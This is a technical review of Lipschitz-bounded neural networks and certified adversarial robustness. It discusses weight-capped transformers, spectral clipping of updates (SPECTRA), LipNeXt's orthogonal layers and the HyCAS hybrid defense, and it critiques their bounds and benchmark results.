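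Both bounds compare RMS norms, which makes them larger than the equivalent Euclidean bounds. An image has 3,072 values and the output has 10 scores, so the conversion factor is √(10/3072), or 0.057, and the Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435. For a lead of 1, they certify radii of 0.82 and 0.0016 on the scale of the network's inputs. The true difference is probably smaller because limiting the norms usually reduces the leads too. Newhouse and colleagues did not report certified accuracy. They also changed the optimizer and the weight constraint together, so the comparison does not show how much of the robustness comes from the cap. The accuracy of 45 percent is very low for CIFAR-10.

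### Language models with bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴

A small language model performed well with a low Lipschitz bound. The transformer, which had 2 million weights and a bound below 2, was trained on Shakespeare's text and predicted the next character correctly 60 percent of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues say the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

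The results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million weights trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The limit on each matrix is in RMS terms, and the last column gives the largest entry in any of the model's internal vectors on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
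| None, original architecture | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1, rescaling | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8, rescaling | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, rescaling | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model needed four times as much training text as the baseline to match its accuracy. LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, reached 30.1 percent accuracy with a bound of about 10¹³⁰. It replaces layer normalization and dot-product attention but does not limit the weights during training.

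The bound is enormous mostly because of how it treats attention. Each matrix can magnify a vector by at most 16, so the two matrices in a block can together magnify it by up to 256. Averaging over the 24 residual connections reduces this to about (23 + 256)/24, or 11.6, per connection. The guaranteed limit on the vectors' RMS norm therefore grows to roughly 10²⁵ by the end of the network. Each attention layer's bound contains the square of this limit, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. In the test batch, no entry exceeded 160, so no RMS norm did either.

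A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but useless for a certificate, because the certified radius would be far smaller than the rounding errors in the calculation. Neither the bound nor the small entries show how sensitive the model is. A sensitive model can have small entries, just as sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. Measuring sensitivity would require examining derivatives or attacks, as Scaman and Virmaux did for their lower bounds.

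Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about text. Replacing one token can change its initial vector by an RMS distance of up to 2, so the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 20 in RMS. If all of that change fell on one of the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens, its score would change by almost 4,500. The bound also needs two corrections. Newhouse and colleagues estimated the norms with only two rounds of the power method, and the rescaled matrices exceeded their limits by around 10 percent. Their formula for the dense blocks also divides by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already accounts for that factor. Removing the extra division would raise the bound by about 6 percent.

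The weight limits made training more stable. Without them, the same architecture failed during training, whereas the models with limits trained successfully without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards. Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz limits in transformers are currently better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

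### Clipping updates instead of weights

Another way to stabilize training is to clip the updates rather than the weights. Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, introduced SPECTRA, an addition to existing optimizers that limits the singular values of each update. In place of exact clipping it uses the smooth function

h(σ) = σ / √(1 + σ²/c²).

With c = 10, an update with singular values 50, 3 and 1 becomes one with 9.8, 2.9 and 0.995.

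Combined with weight decay, this limits the weights; without it, thousands of small updates in the same direction could add up to a large matrix. By the same argument as for Muon, the norm of a weight matrix can't stay above αc/λ, where α is a scaling factor that equals 1 for square matrices. The recommended settings, c = 10 and λ = 0.1, give square matrices a limit of 100. For ten of them in a row, the product of the limits is 10²⁰. A bound for the whole network would also have to cover attention and normalization, and Jiang and colleagues don't derive bounds for those.

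SPECTRA improved training, which was its purpose. For a language model with 780 million weights, it lowered AdamW's final loss from 2.608 to 2.582 and added about 2 percent to the time per step. AdamW alone reached 2.590 with 20 percent more steps. For a model with 820 million weights, SPECTRA raised average accuracy on ten standard tasks from 49.8 to 50.3 percent with AdamW, and from 49.8 to 51.6 percent with Signum, an optimizer that uses only the signs of the averaged gradient.

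### LipNeXt and orthogonal updates

Certified image classifiers grew much larger in 2026 by avoiding attention. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January, uses only 1-Lipschitz steps, and most of its weights form orthogonal matrices.

Earlier orthogonal layers computed an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights every time the network ran during training. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and changes it by multiplication:

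X ← X exp(Δ).

The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then uses the rest to form a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ. As in the skew exponential layer of Singla and Feizi, exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so multiplying X by it keeps X orthogonal. That layer needs more terms of the exponential series because its matrix can be large. Here the learning rate keeps Δ small, and when its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use only I + Δ + Δ²/2.

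This shortened series makes the singular values too large by less than one part in a million per update. The errors would accumulate over a long run, so after each pass through the data, Hu and colleagues compute the matrix's singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ and replace the matrix with UVᵀ. They also average the recent updates every few steps. Dropping either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by just under one percentage point.

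The method is fast enough for very large networks. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with one billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a 2025 network that makes convolutions orthogonal at each frequency, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million weights.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

LipNeXt shifts some channels between pixels, because an orthogonal matrix that acts on the channels at one pixel can't combine information from different pixels. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts one sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, leaves the other three quarters in place, and then multiplies by Rᵀ. The shifts wrap around at the edges, so they only reorder values and preserve length.

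Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a circular convolution with one channel and a stride of 1 preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A distance-preserving convolution of this kind can therefore only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

A single-channel convolution can have all its singular values equal to 1 only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight. The squared singular values are c₀ + 2c₁ cos θ + 2c₂ cos 2θ + …, where cᵢ is the sum of products of weights i positions apart. For all of them to equal 1, every cᵢ except c₀ has to be zero. But if a kernel has several nonzero weights, the cᵢ for the distance between the two outermost ones is just their product, which can't be zero.

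This argument requires a signal about twice as long as the kernel, because products that wrap around a shorter signal can cancel. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance between signals of length 3, although it has three nonzero weights. Hu and colleagues state the theorem without this condition, but the omission makes no difference for small kernels on ordinary images.

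The theorem doesn't rule out orthogonal convolutions with several channels and small kernels, and LipNeXt's shifting step is one. The step multiplies by R, shifts, and multiplies by Rᵀ, which together make a convolution whose kernel covers a pixel and its four neighbors. It is therefore an implicitly linear layer whose singular values all equal 1, even though Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free.

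After the shift, each block multiplies by another orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without any shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 percent. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4 percent, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were. A learned signal that marks each position raised accuracy by about one point.

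### Certified accuracy by model size

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. LiResNet is an earlier residual network that uses the power method to limit its norms.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
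| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt had slightly higher certified accuracy than BRONet at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size without more data raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small training set. When trained with generated images, the largest LipNeXt came within about 3 points of the clean accuracy of the ordinary network that Cisse and colleagues trained in 2017. It had more than seven times as many weights as BRONet, but its certified accuracy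 at radius 108/255 was only 1.3 points higher.

ImageNet has far more images, and there size helped more consistently. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network on ImageNet | Weights | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
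| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 8-point gain at radius 1 is measured against a network about forty times smaller. At 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use here. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added about one point at either radius. In tests on 400 of the classes, wider networks kept improving, but going from 64 to 128 layers no longer helped. Radius 1 is also a small change, since spreading it evenly over a 224 × 224 color image alters each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

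These certificates assume that the matrices are exactly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, so if rounding raised each matrix's norm by 0.1 percent, the product bound would be about 1.10 and all certified radii would be about 10 percent too large.

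### Hybrid convolution defenses

Randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is probabilistic, still certifies more ImageNet images at radius 1 than LipNeXt does. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its defense, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel branches that contain random filters, random noise and convolutions limited to norm 1. It also adds noise to the input image and averages over many runs.

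Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 41.1 percent on ImageNet at radius 1, compared with 39.1 percent for the best earlier smoothing method in their comparison. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, HyCAS reached 56.7 percent, compared with 51.4 percent.

However, part of the certificate is doubtful. Each HyCAS block adds a 1-Lipschitz noise step to a 1-Lipschitz core, so its bound is 2. Dhar and colleagues state that a network of stacked blocks also has a bound of 2, and they use this to certify a radius of one quarter of the lead. But bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so ten blocks have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 unless a further argument establishes a lower one.

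Some of the reported figures appear to depend on this step. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, HyCAS certifies 8.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2. For that radius, the standard smoothing certificate would require that fewer than one in 10¹⁵ noisy copies change the classifier's answer, which no practical number of samples could establish.
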